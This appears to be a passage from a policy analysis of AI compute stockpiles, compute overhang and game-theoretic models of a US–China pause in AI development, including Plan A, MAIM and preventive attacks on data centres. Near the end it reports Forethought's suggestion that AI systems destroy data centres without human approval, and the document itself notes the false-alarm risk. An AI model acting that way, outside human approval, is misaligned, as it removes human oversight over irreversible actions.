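| H20 | April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

These totals don't distinguish the chips that buyers put into use from those they kept for later. Press reports are better evidence that Chinese companies bought early. *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (Financial Times, August 2023) reported that four companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for that year and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The October 2023 controls then put the 2024 deliveries in doubt. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Reuters, 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were storing the fast memory that AI chips need.

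That memory may be the more valuable reserve, because Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, cannot get enough of it. Epoch AI expects the shortage to remain Huawei's main constraint until about 2028, so each unit of stored memory could go into a chip that Huawei could not otherwise make. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

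Smugglers have added to the stock after each control took effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, somewhat more than ChinaTalk's figure. The estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. American planners estimating how soon China could train a certain model have to work with this uncertainty, as do Chinese planners predicting what American companies would do with their much larger stock.

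American policy on chip exports to China has gone back and forth. The government lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, after which China restricted imports of the chip. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts 250,000 H200 chips that Nvidia has made for China. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so these would add more compute than all of China's H20s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If Chinese buyers think Washington may reverse its policy again, they have good reason to order more chips than they need now.

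### How many copies a cluster can run

A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run it. A short calculation gives a rough limit on how many copies the chips can run.

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, a model with *N* weights does about 2*N* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Training on one token costs about three times as much, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each weight. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A cluster that does this in *T* seconds performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Since each new token takes 2*N* operations, the cluster can generate

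(6*ND* / *T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* / *T* tokens a second.

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs a correspondingly larger cluster to finish training in the same time.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 2.3 million tokens a second. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so the same cluster can generate about 7 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people usually read, the cluster can run about 140,000 copies at once.

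Such a cluster would be small by current standards. An H100 has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the model has 1 trillion weights and the chips reach 40 per cent of that peak, the cluster needs about 17,500 H100s. OpenAI had about a hundred times as many at the end of 2025, so by the same calculation it could have run 14 million copies.

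The true numbers would be much lower, mainly because of how chips use their memory. During training, a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. A copy that is writing has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory every time. Operators run many copies together so that each fetch serves all of them, but each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, which limits how many fit. If these losses reduced the cluster to a tenth of its training speed, it would run 14,000 copies. The copies also have to read, and a copy checking a large program for flaws may read far more than it writes.

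Reinforcement learning teaches models to write long passages of reasoning before they answer, so each copy gets less done. At 50 tokens a second, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than three minutes to answer. But if half of the 100 days went to reinforcement learning, the cluster must have processed its 20 trillion tokens in the other 50 days, twice as fast as the formula implies. The figure of 140,000 is therefore an upper bound only for a cluster that spent the whole period on ordinary training.

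Newer hardware is reducing the losses. Epoch AI has an index of how well chips run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The index accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A government that tracked only raw compute would underestimate how many copies of a model its rival could run.

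### Compute overhang

If an agreement stopped companies from training more capable models but they kept buying chips, they would also accumulate more chips than development was using. This surplus is called a *compute overhang*, and developers could use all of it at once when the agreement ended.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. After four doublings, a two-year pause would end with 16 times as much compute. Under the square-root assumption, research would move 4 times as fast. Extra compute would also shorten the time a country has to respond to a secret breach of the pause.

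Actual growth has been slower than Gan assumes. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. It puts growth in the amount that buyers add each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. The table shows what would be left after two years at different growth rates if no chips wore out.

| During a two-year pause | Compute at the end | Pace of research |
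|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every six months | 16 times | 4 times |
| Stock grows 3.3 times a year | 10.9 times | 3.3 times |
| Stock grows 2.5 times a year | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Purchases stop growing | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Purchases stop | no change | no change |

The fourth row assumes that the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year when the pause began, and that buyers then kept adding chips at the same rate as on the first day.

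Better algorithms could make the jump larger. Researchers would keep looking for methods that need less compute, and could use existing models to help. If those methods halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, they would cut it to an eighth in two years. With 16 times the chips as well, the first training runs after the pause could have 128 times the effective compute of runs before it.

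Much of that jump would only make up for growth lost during the pause. The compute behind the leading models has been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, so without a pause it would have grown by a factor of 16 to 25 in two years. An overhang therefore makes a pause less effective than its length suggests, but it would not normally make powerful models arrive earlier than they would have without the pause. The danger is that two years of improvements might arrive in a few months, leaving rivals less time to notice and respond.

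Several bottlenecks could slow developers who redirect stockpiled compute to training. Researchers often have to test a method in a large training run before they can trust it, and a pause would forbid such runs. More compute is also less useful without more good training data or more reinforcement learning tasks. Many of the new chips would be serving customers in different places, and developers would have to reconnect them or build new sites before using them for one very large run.

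Companies might also buy fewer chips. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and to take up most of the operating profits of the largest buyers. Some of that spending is a bet on better models, which a pause would delay. But companies also need chips to run existing models, and demand for those models has been growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Purchases would therefore probably slow rather than stop, which makes a sixteenfold overhang unlikely after two years. A government that expected its rival to break the agreement might still pay for extra chips.

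### How fast algorithms improve

Whether an overhang leads to a jump also depends on how much algorithms would improve during the pause, and estimates of that differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that image-recognition programs needed 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from language models and found faster progress. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He had access to his company's unpublished methods, but he did not explain how he reached the figure.

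To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). After adding estimates from other studies, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the work of Ho and colleagues.

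| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 20 months or more | up to 2.3 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 8 times (range 3.3 to 28) |
| Amodei, leading models | 6 months | 16 times |

Scale appears to be the main reason the two language estimates differ. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save a larger share of compute as models grow. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. When they allowed for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain. A single rate of algorithmic progress is therefore misleading, because the same method may save little compute in a small model and a lot in a large one. The figures for images and text also leave out most of what developers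 have since gained from reinforcement learning.

During a pause, researchers who could train only small models might see modest gains, closer to the first row of the table. Some of their ideas might help far more at full scale, but they could not be sure which ones. When the pause ended, developers would first have to use some of their accumulated compute to find out.

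## How long can a pause in AI development last while compute keeps growing?

If rivals paused AI development but kept adding compute, a secret programme begun late in the pause would advance faster than one begun early. A rival that would have needed a year to catch up at the start of the pause might need only six months two years later. The other side would then have less time to respond, even if nobody had cheated before then and the gap between the two sides' models had stayed the same.

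### The pause in Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published Plan A, the most detailed proposal for such a pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

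In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and first stop all new training runs while they negotiate the details. Companies then train better models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In 2035 the models reach the level of the best human experts, and development stops for five years, until 2040, while people and models work on making later systems safe.

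In the Plan A scenario, two countries declare their chips and let each other audit the data centres that hold them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped to write the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project team thinks a secret military programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

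Plan A deliberately lets compute grow during the pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives two reasons: plentiful compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, and chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which a secret programme could copy. The drawback is a compute overhang, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls "dry tinder" and which could allow rapid AI progress if the pause ended.

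Gan's model tests whether two rivals would keep such an agreement, and for how long.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

In the model, the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader, for example by training on the output of the leader's models or by using methods the leader discovered. Gan calls the second route *diffusion*. Let *G* be the gap between the two sides, *a* the amount of it that the follower closes each month by its own research, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks each month by

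*a* + *δG*.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are 4 to 8 months behind American ones and would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 13 per cent. If the initial gap is 100 points, the follower at first gains 13.2 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower gains only 69 points in the first six months and needs another six to gain the remaining 31.

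Those figures are for a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research accelerates with more compute and better models, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Under the square-root assumption, with compute doubling every six months, the follower's capacity for its own research doubles every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause therefore does its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day, but diffusion is no faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months for a programme that starts on the first day to 8.61 months for one that starts after a year and 5.74 months for one that starts after two.

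Inspectors who compared the two sides' models would see no change. A monitoring standard that was adequate at first could also become useless without anyone relaxing it. Suppose the leader can detect cheating within ten months. That is soon enough when the pause begins, but a follower that starts cheating a year later will overtake the leader before the leader notices.

### Why each side is tempted to cheat

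Gan then asks whether two governments would accept a pause and keep to it. At a review date, each chooses whether to stay paused or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control. The chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, rises with the number of countries that advance.

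| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Value if the country survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other stays paused (*T*) | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (*R*) | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It stays paused and the other advances (*S*) | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For example, *C* is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

Under Gan's payoffs, no amount of trust could sustain restraint without inspection, although enough trust could do so in the nuclear rebuilding game. A country's payoff is 3.2 for advancing alone and 2.5 for mutual restraint, so each would rather advance even if it were certain that the other would pause, and only the risk of discovery can keep them to the agreement.

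### What monitoring has to achieve

Let *w* be the response window in months, here the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a cheat. The chance that a cheat escapes notice for the whole window is then e^(−*mw*). A cheat who escapes gets *T*, and one whom the other side catches in time ends up in a race and gets *R*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

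*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*)*T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*))*R*.

Rearranged, this is

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

The quantity *ξ* measures the temptation to cheat. With Gan's payoffs, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, monitoring must therefore reach an intensity of 0.383/12, or 0.032 per month. This gives the other side only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because being caught cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

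Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains *C* − *R*, or 1.5, more from a pause than from a race, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. If a unit of monitoring costs *η*, the country will buy at most (*C* − *R*)/*η* units. Gan sets *η* at 27, so the limit is 0.056 units.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
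| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

When the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, the pause needs as much monitoring as either country will accept. Gan calls this length the *critical window*, and in the example the window shrinks to it at month 18.9. At month 24 the two countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave each with less than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

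The date moves a great deal with the cost of monitoring and with the time a country needs to restart.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| Baseline | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| Double | never holds | never holds | never holds |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, so the figure of 31.8 does not mark a failure of deterrence. At half the cost, the critical window is 3.45 months. In a pause as long as Plan A's, Gan's catch-up equation would reach 3.45 months at about month 37, nearly two years before the pause ends.

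The agreement deters cheating by making it a poor bet on average, which is weaker deterrence than most governments would want. At the threshold, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both sides bought all the monitoring they were willing to pay for, a country that cheated at the start of the pause would have a 51 per cent chance of escaping notice. Keeping the chance of missing a breakout to one in five or less would require more than twice as much monitoring as either side will pay for.

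### Rivals that are closer together

The follower in the main example has far less compute than the leader and relies mostly on diffusion. Gan also considers followers that are just as far behind but do more of the work themselves.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
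| 61% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| none, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 | never holds |
| none, with the leader's compute | 4.4 | never holds |

A follower's own research does not slow down as the gap with the leader closes, and it speeds up as compute grows. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window of 3.45 months would be shorter than that follower's 4.4 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

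When the two sides have equally capable models, a side that cheats takes the lead on the first day, so the response window must be redefined as the time it needs to build a decisive lead. If six months of progress is enough, no agreement can hold at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months of progress, an agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. In the nuclear example, equal rebuilding speeds kept the first side's monopoly short. Equality is less reassuring with AI because compute keeps growing, so a lead of any given size takes less time to build each year.

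### Safety research as part of the deal

During the pause, both countries continue AI safety research, and Gan simulates how much this lowers the risk of catastrophe. If both countries race, the risk is 80 per cent. A mutual pause of one year reduces it to 27 per cent, two years to 7 per cent, three years to 2.3 per cent and four years to 1.5 per cent. Nearly all the benefit comes in the first two or three years, which matters if the agreement becomes harder to sustain after that.

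These low figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other's, perhaps through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, a two-year pause still leaves a 79 per cent risk, because the second country finishes its AI with much weaker safety research.

Gan therefore considers an agreement that also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research. In a three-year pause, this requirement reduces the simulated risk by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoff table, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each side will accept a higher monitoring cost, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement holds until month 25.5. The requirement would still help if it raised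 the monitoring cost by less than 27 per cent.

The mechanism makes sense, but the extra six or seven months are only an illustration, since they come from applying a simulated percentage to a number that Gan chose.

### How firm are the dates?

Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Small changes to these values greatly change how long the agreement would hold. If full control were worth 5 instead of 4, the critical window would be about 8.1 months under the same formulas, and the agreement would hold until roughly month 14. If it were worth 3, the agreement would hold until about month 30. The agreement would also hold only until month 2.9 if the leader expected 60 per cent of the control after a race, because the follower would then have less to gain from restraint.

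In the game, being overtaken is also a decisive loss, but the simulation does not support that assumption. If the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader does not respond, the follower passes the leader's frozen level. It then has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own research, which runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. The dates therefore apply only where a temporary lead can bring a lasting gain.

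Deterrence also requires that a government that catches a cheat would rather restart development than stay paused. Restarting has the higher payoff in the table, 1.0 against 0.6, but those figures are based on a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race. In the simulation the risk is 80 per cent. At that level, restarting would recover control worth only 0.4 on average, while the extra development would reduce the payoff by 0.6. The government would do better to stay paused, and the cheat would know this, so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

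In Gan's model, 6.1 months of safety research make a race safe enough for the threat to restart to be believable, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, so that full-speed development by one country carries a 25 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start. However, the countries then gain so little from pausing that they will hardly pay for monitoring, and the agreement fails almost at once. Stability in the model therefore requires AI to be dangerous enough for restraint to be valuable, but not so dangerous that no country would dare to restart.

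Even when all the conditions hold, both countries could still race, because a country that expects its rival to advance should advance too. The paper is a preprint by a single economist, and it takes its starting estimates of the follower's lag, the catch-up time and the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It is most useful for identifying which conditions shorten a pause, since its figures in months mean little outside that example.

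### When AGI seems close

A different model leads to a similar conclusion. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon study two states that might race towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Each state first decides how much more closely to oversee its own AI industry than it would for domestic reasons alone. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

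In this model, verification deters cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish a cheater. As a simplified example, suppose a secret advance is worth 10 units to the cheater, and discovery brings a penalty of 1 unit for every month until AGI arrives. If monitors catch half of all violations immediately, cheating is not worthwhile as long as AGI is at least 20 months away. If AGI is less than 10 months away, cheating is worthwhile even when discovery is certain.

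Gan's window closes at the pace of chip production, which rivals can estimate in advance, but expectations about AGI can change suddenly after one surprising result. Plan A would pause development when models are already as capable as the best human experts, and both governments might well believe then that a decisive advance was close. Their impatience and the growth in compute could then weaken the agreement at the same time.

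Sytsma and Moon find that fear of catastrophe by itself deters some cheating, because a state that expects to share in a disaster has less reason to risk one. This fear does not deter a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. For that case, they recommend penalties or rewards that would apply after AGI arrives and depend on how each state behaved before. These would have to be set up while ordinary punishment still works, and they would have to bind a country that might be strong enough to ignore them by the time they apply.

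Their first stage adds a condition that Gan's model omits, which is that a government must be able to see what its own companies are doing before it can prove to a rival that it is complying. If each state doubts that the other will build this oversight, neither may build it, and restraint can fail even though both would prefer it.

### Would Plan A's pause last five years?

Gan's main example differs from Plan A in several ways, some of which favour the plan. One is that Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, which would multiply it by about a thousand during the plan's five-year pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the project's figures for 2034 to 2040, which correspond to growth of 1.3 to 2 times a year. At the middle of that range, compute would grow about tenfold during the pause.

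Plan A would also make the two countries more evenly matched, because companies would have to publish their algorithms and Forethought expects China to nearly catch up in compute. Gan's formula for equally capable rivals is therefore a better guide than the main example. The table shows the formula's results for slower growth, assuming that 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive.

| Growth of compute | Holds until, at baseline monitoring cost | Holds until, at half the cost |
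|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months (Gan) | month 12 | month 26 |
| Doubles every 12 months (Plan A, fastest) | month 22 | month 48 |
| Doubles every 18 months (Plan A, middle) | month 31 | the whole five years |
| Doubles every 36 months (Plan A, slowest) | the whole five years | the whole five years |

On these figures a five-year pause is possible but needs slow growth, cheap monitoring or both.

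Inspections could also limit the compute available to a cheat. Gan assumes that the cheat secretly runs its entire research programme, but under Plan A nearly all of its chips would be in audited data centres, so a hidden programme might have only 1.5 per cent of them. By the square-root rule, that would support about 12 per cent of its normal research speed. If the hidden stock could not grow, Gan's equation would give a catch-up time of about 33 months instead of 12, and that time would not shrink during the pause. The plan's case against small secret programmes is therefore fairly strong, though it depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips.

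A country could instead take over the audited data centres that already run its models. A government that seized nuclear plants under the 1946 scheme would still have had to build bombs, but one that seized a data centre might have very little left to do. In Gan's example, the pause begins when AI can automate AI engineering. Plan A pauses at a level near the top of Gan's scale, where research runs ten times as fast with the same compute. The 12 months assumed in the table could therefore be far too long.

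Forethought's main concern is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI and each advance speeds up the next. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times as fast. In the scenario, compute grows a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

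Nobody knows whether such an explosion is possible, and extrapolating over a ten-thousandfold increase is risky. Under Gan's square-root rule, the same growth would make research 100 times as fast, so a year of research would still take less than four days. At either speed, governments would have almost no time to confirm what had happened and agree on a response. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the pause could make one possible by giving compute time to grow.

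The agreement could also fail without a breakout. A member of the Plan A team estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 29 per cent over a five-year pause. The team thinks this is a bigger danger than a secret programme, which one member gives around a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the deal or being on course to do so.

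### Destroying the extra compute

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction* to deal with the overhang it would create. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily destroy the other's. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If the deal collapsed, both sides would fall back on smaller stocks of chips kept in "cold storage", in roughly the same proportions as they held before the agreement.

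Plan A reverses the Acheson-Lilienthal arrangement by putting each power's compute where that power cannot defend it. Under the timing test, the victim would only have to stop the cheat's machines, which should take much less time than matching the cheat's progress. Plan A argues that data centres farther from the opponent would be worse, because a country might fight to keep them or its opponent might decide that attacking them was not worth it.

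Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centres if it cheated. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own, and the United States might already have copied its best model to a safe place. The return to cold storage would also reduce China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth. Fear of retaliation discourages a first attack in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage governments from punishing cheating, because the punishment is itself the first attack.

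Enforcing the pause by destroying both sides' data centres would do more economic damage every year. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry to stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, and by the late 2030s those factories and industry would make up most of the economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling a dispute before they resort to this destruction. A government with ambiguous evidence of cheating would have to choose between doing very little and wrecking both economies, and Ikle's work on arms control violations suggests that it would hesitate. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres before anyone had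 checked it.

Forethought leans towards avoiding the overhang by banning new compute and letting software improve slowly under supervision. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would then stay at 12 months, well above the critical window, however long the pause lasted. The two countries would lose the spare compute that makes safer methods practical, and new algorithms would leak to secret programmes more easily than chips. But the countries could lift a ban on chips later if it proved too strict, whereas few owners would agree to give up data centres they had already built.

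## Does a rival's AI reserve give a state reason to attack first?

Under Plan A, the two governments would agree in advance that each could destroy the other's data centres. Without such an agreement, a government that feared its rival's models and chips might still consider attacking them. A *preventive attack* is one a state makes because it expects to be worse off if it waits. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

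### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why they may fail to settle even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A state that is growing stronger would have to promise not to exploit its strength later. Both sides would welcome such a promise, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains.

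Suppose two states share a benefit, such as the income from a disputed territory, worth 1 a year. The rising state would win a war this year with probability *p* and next year with probability *p* + Δ. A war destroys a share *d* of the benefit for good, and the winner takes the rest. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year. If it waits, it will have to give the rising state as much as that state could then win by fighting, which is (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*). A declining state that cares about the long run does better by fighting now if

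(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), or Δ > *d* / (1 − *d*).

| Share of the benefit that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning that makes war worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% or more | no shift is large enough |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If war destroys 20 per cent of the benefit, a shift of 30 points in one year is enough to cause a war. If the same shift is spread over three years, it stays below the threshold at 10 points a year, and the rising state can offer its rival enough each year to keep the peace.

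A reserve of weights and compute mainly makes a shift in power faster, but it also makes promises of restraint harder to believe. The owner could promise to keep its chips working for customers, but it would still have the chips and could put them to other uses. Even deleting a model in front of inspectors would not prove that no copy existed.

The size of the shift is much less certain, because a model may lose its lead before an army learns to use it. How destructive a war would be depends mostly on the weapons each side already has. A government might still be tempted to believe that it could avoid a full war by making one limited attack on a rival's large data centres.

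### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the prospect of such attacks could keep the peace. They expect any state that makes a bid for AI dominance to provoke its rivals into disabling the project, and call this condition *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the rivals would act without waiting to see whether the state could control a very powerful AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would leave the rivals at the state's mercy.

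The possible responses range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and threats against other assets. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They argue that a government that understood its position would not attempt a monopoly, because an AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

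Hendrycks and colleagues think states must work to keep the standoff stable. They argue that each government should know in advance which actions would provoke which response, and should build its data centres far from cities. Inspections should help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification, and do not want it to last for decades.

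Under MAIM, as under Plan A, the punishment is the first attack, and a state launches it because of what it thinks its rival's project will become. Powell describes this kind of preventive attack.

The threat of attack can prevent conflict only if a rival that holds back expects to be left alone. This is simplest when holding back means stopping a training run. A government that already has a powerful model in storage and spare chips to run it has no equivalent step. Its rivals may fear the reserve as much as an active project, and it cannot easily reassure them without giving up something useful.

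### Can rivals see what they are supposed to deter?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has objected to MAIM because he thinks AI progress is hard to observe. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller also expects outsiders to struggle to follow a rival's progress towards AGI. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a military model or answering customers' questions.

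Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose one in ten of a rival's large projects is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies identify 80 per cent of those bids but also flag 20 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would give 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones. A government that attacked after every warning would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

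Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied the same difficulty in *Known Unknowns* (2014), a model of states that can choose to build up their military power. If rivals can see the build-up, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide the build-up may try to complete it before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. States are more likely to attack a country that is not arming when preventive attacks are more effective. Better sabotage could therefore make MAIM less stable unless states' intelligence on their rivals also improved.

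Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on and that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They call this idea speculative.

In another essay for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states would accept inspections of their most general models. Inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. But Vaynman and Volpe expect most breakthroughs to become public quickly, because companies want customers and investors to know about them. That would help a rival keep track of the models a company sells, but it would help much less with a model that a company or government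 keeps in reserve.

### Would the threat be believable?

A physical attack on the territory of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. A government might therefore doubt that its rival would attack over a training run, and continue with its project.

MAIM relies partly on milder responses for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that covert sabotage may be hard to distinguish from a technical fault, which reduces the danger of retaliation. It also weakens deterrence, because a developer that blames a failed training run on bad luck will probably try again. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. Repeated sabotage would also lead developers to improve their security. A rival could therefore often survive the more credible threats most easily.

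A state that feared for its survival might accept much greater risks. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The episode shows that a government can worry enough about a rival's future power to consider an attack and still be reluctant to carry it out.

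Sabotage would not have to be certain to succeed to discourage a bid for dominance. In Gan's game, a roughly one-in-three chance of being caught in time was enough to make cheating not worth the risk, provided that being caught led to a race instead of victory. A similar chance of successful sabotage might be enough.

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a more pessimistic view. It argues that the United States and China would race to build AGI even if they thought it dangerously unsafe, because both would share the risk of disaster but only the winner would gain an overwhelming advantage. The article calls this situation the "suicide region" and argues that deterrence offers no way out. A state might even release an unfinished system to prevent its rival from acting first.

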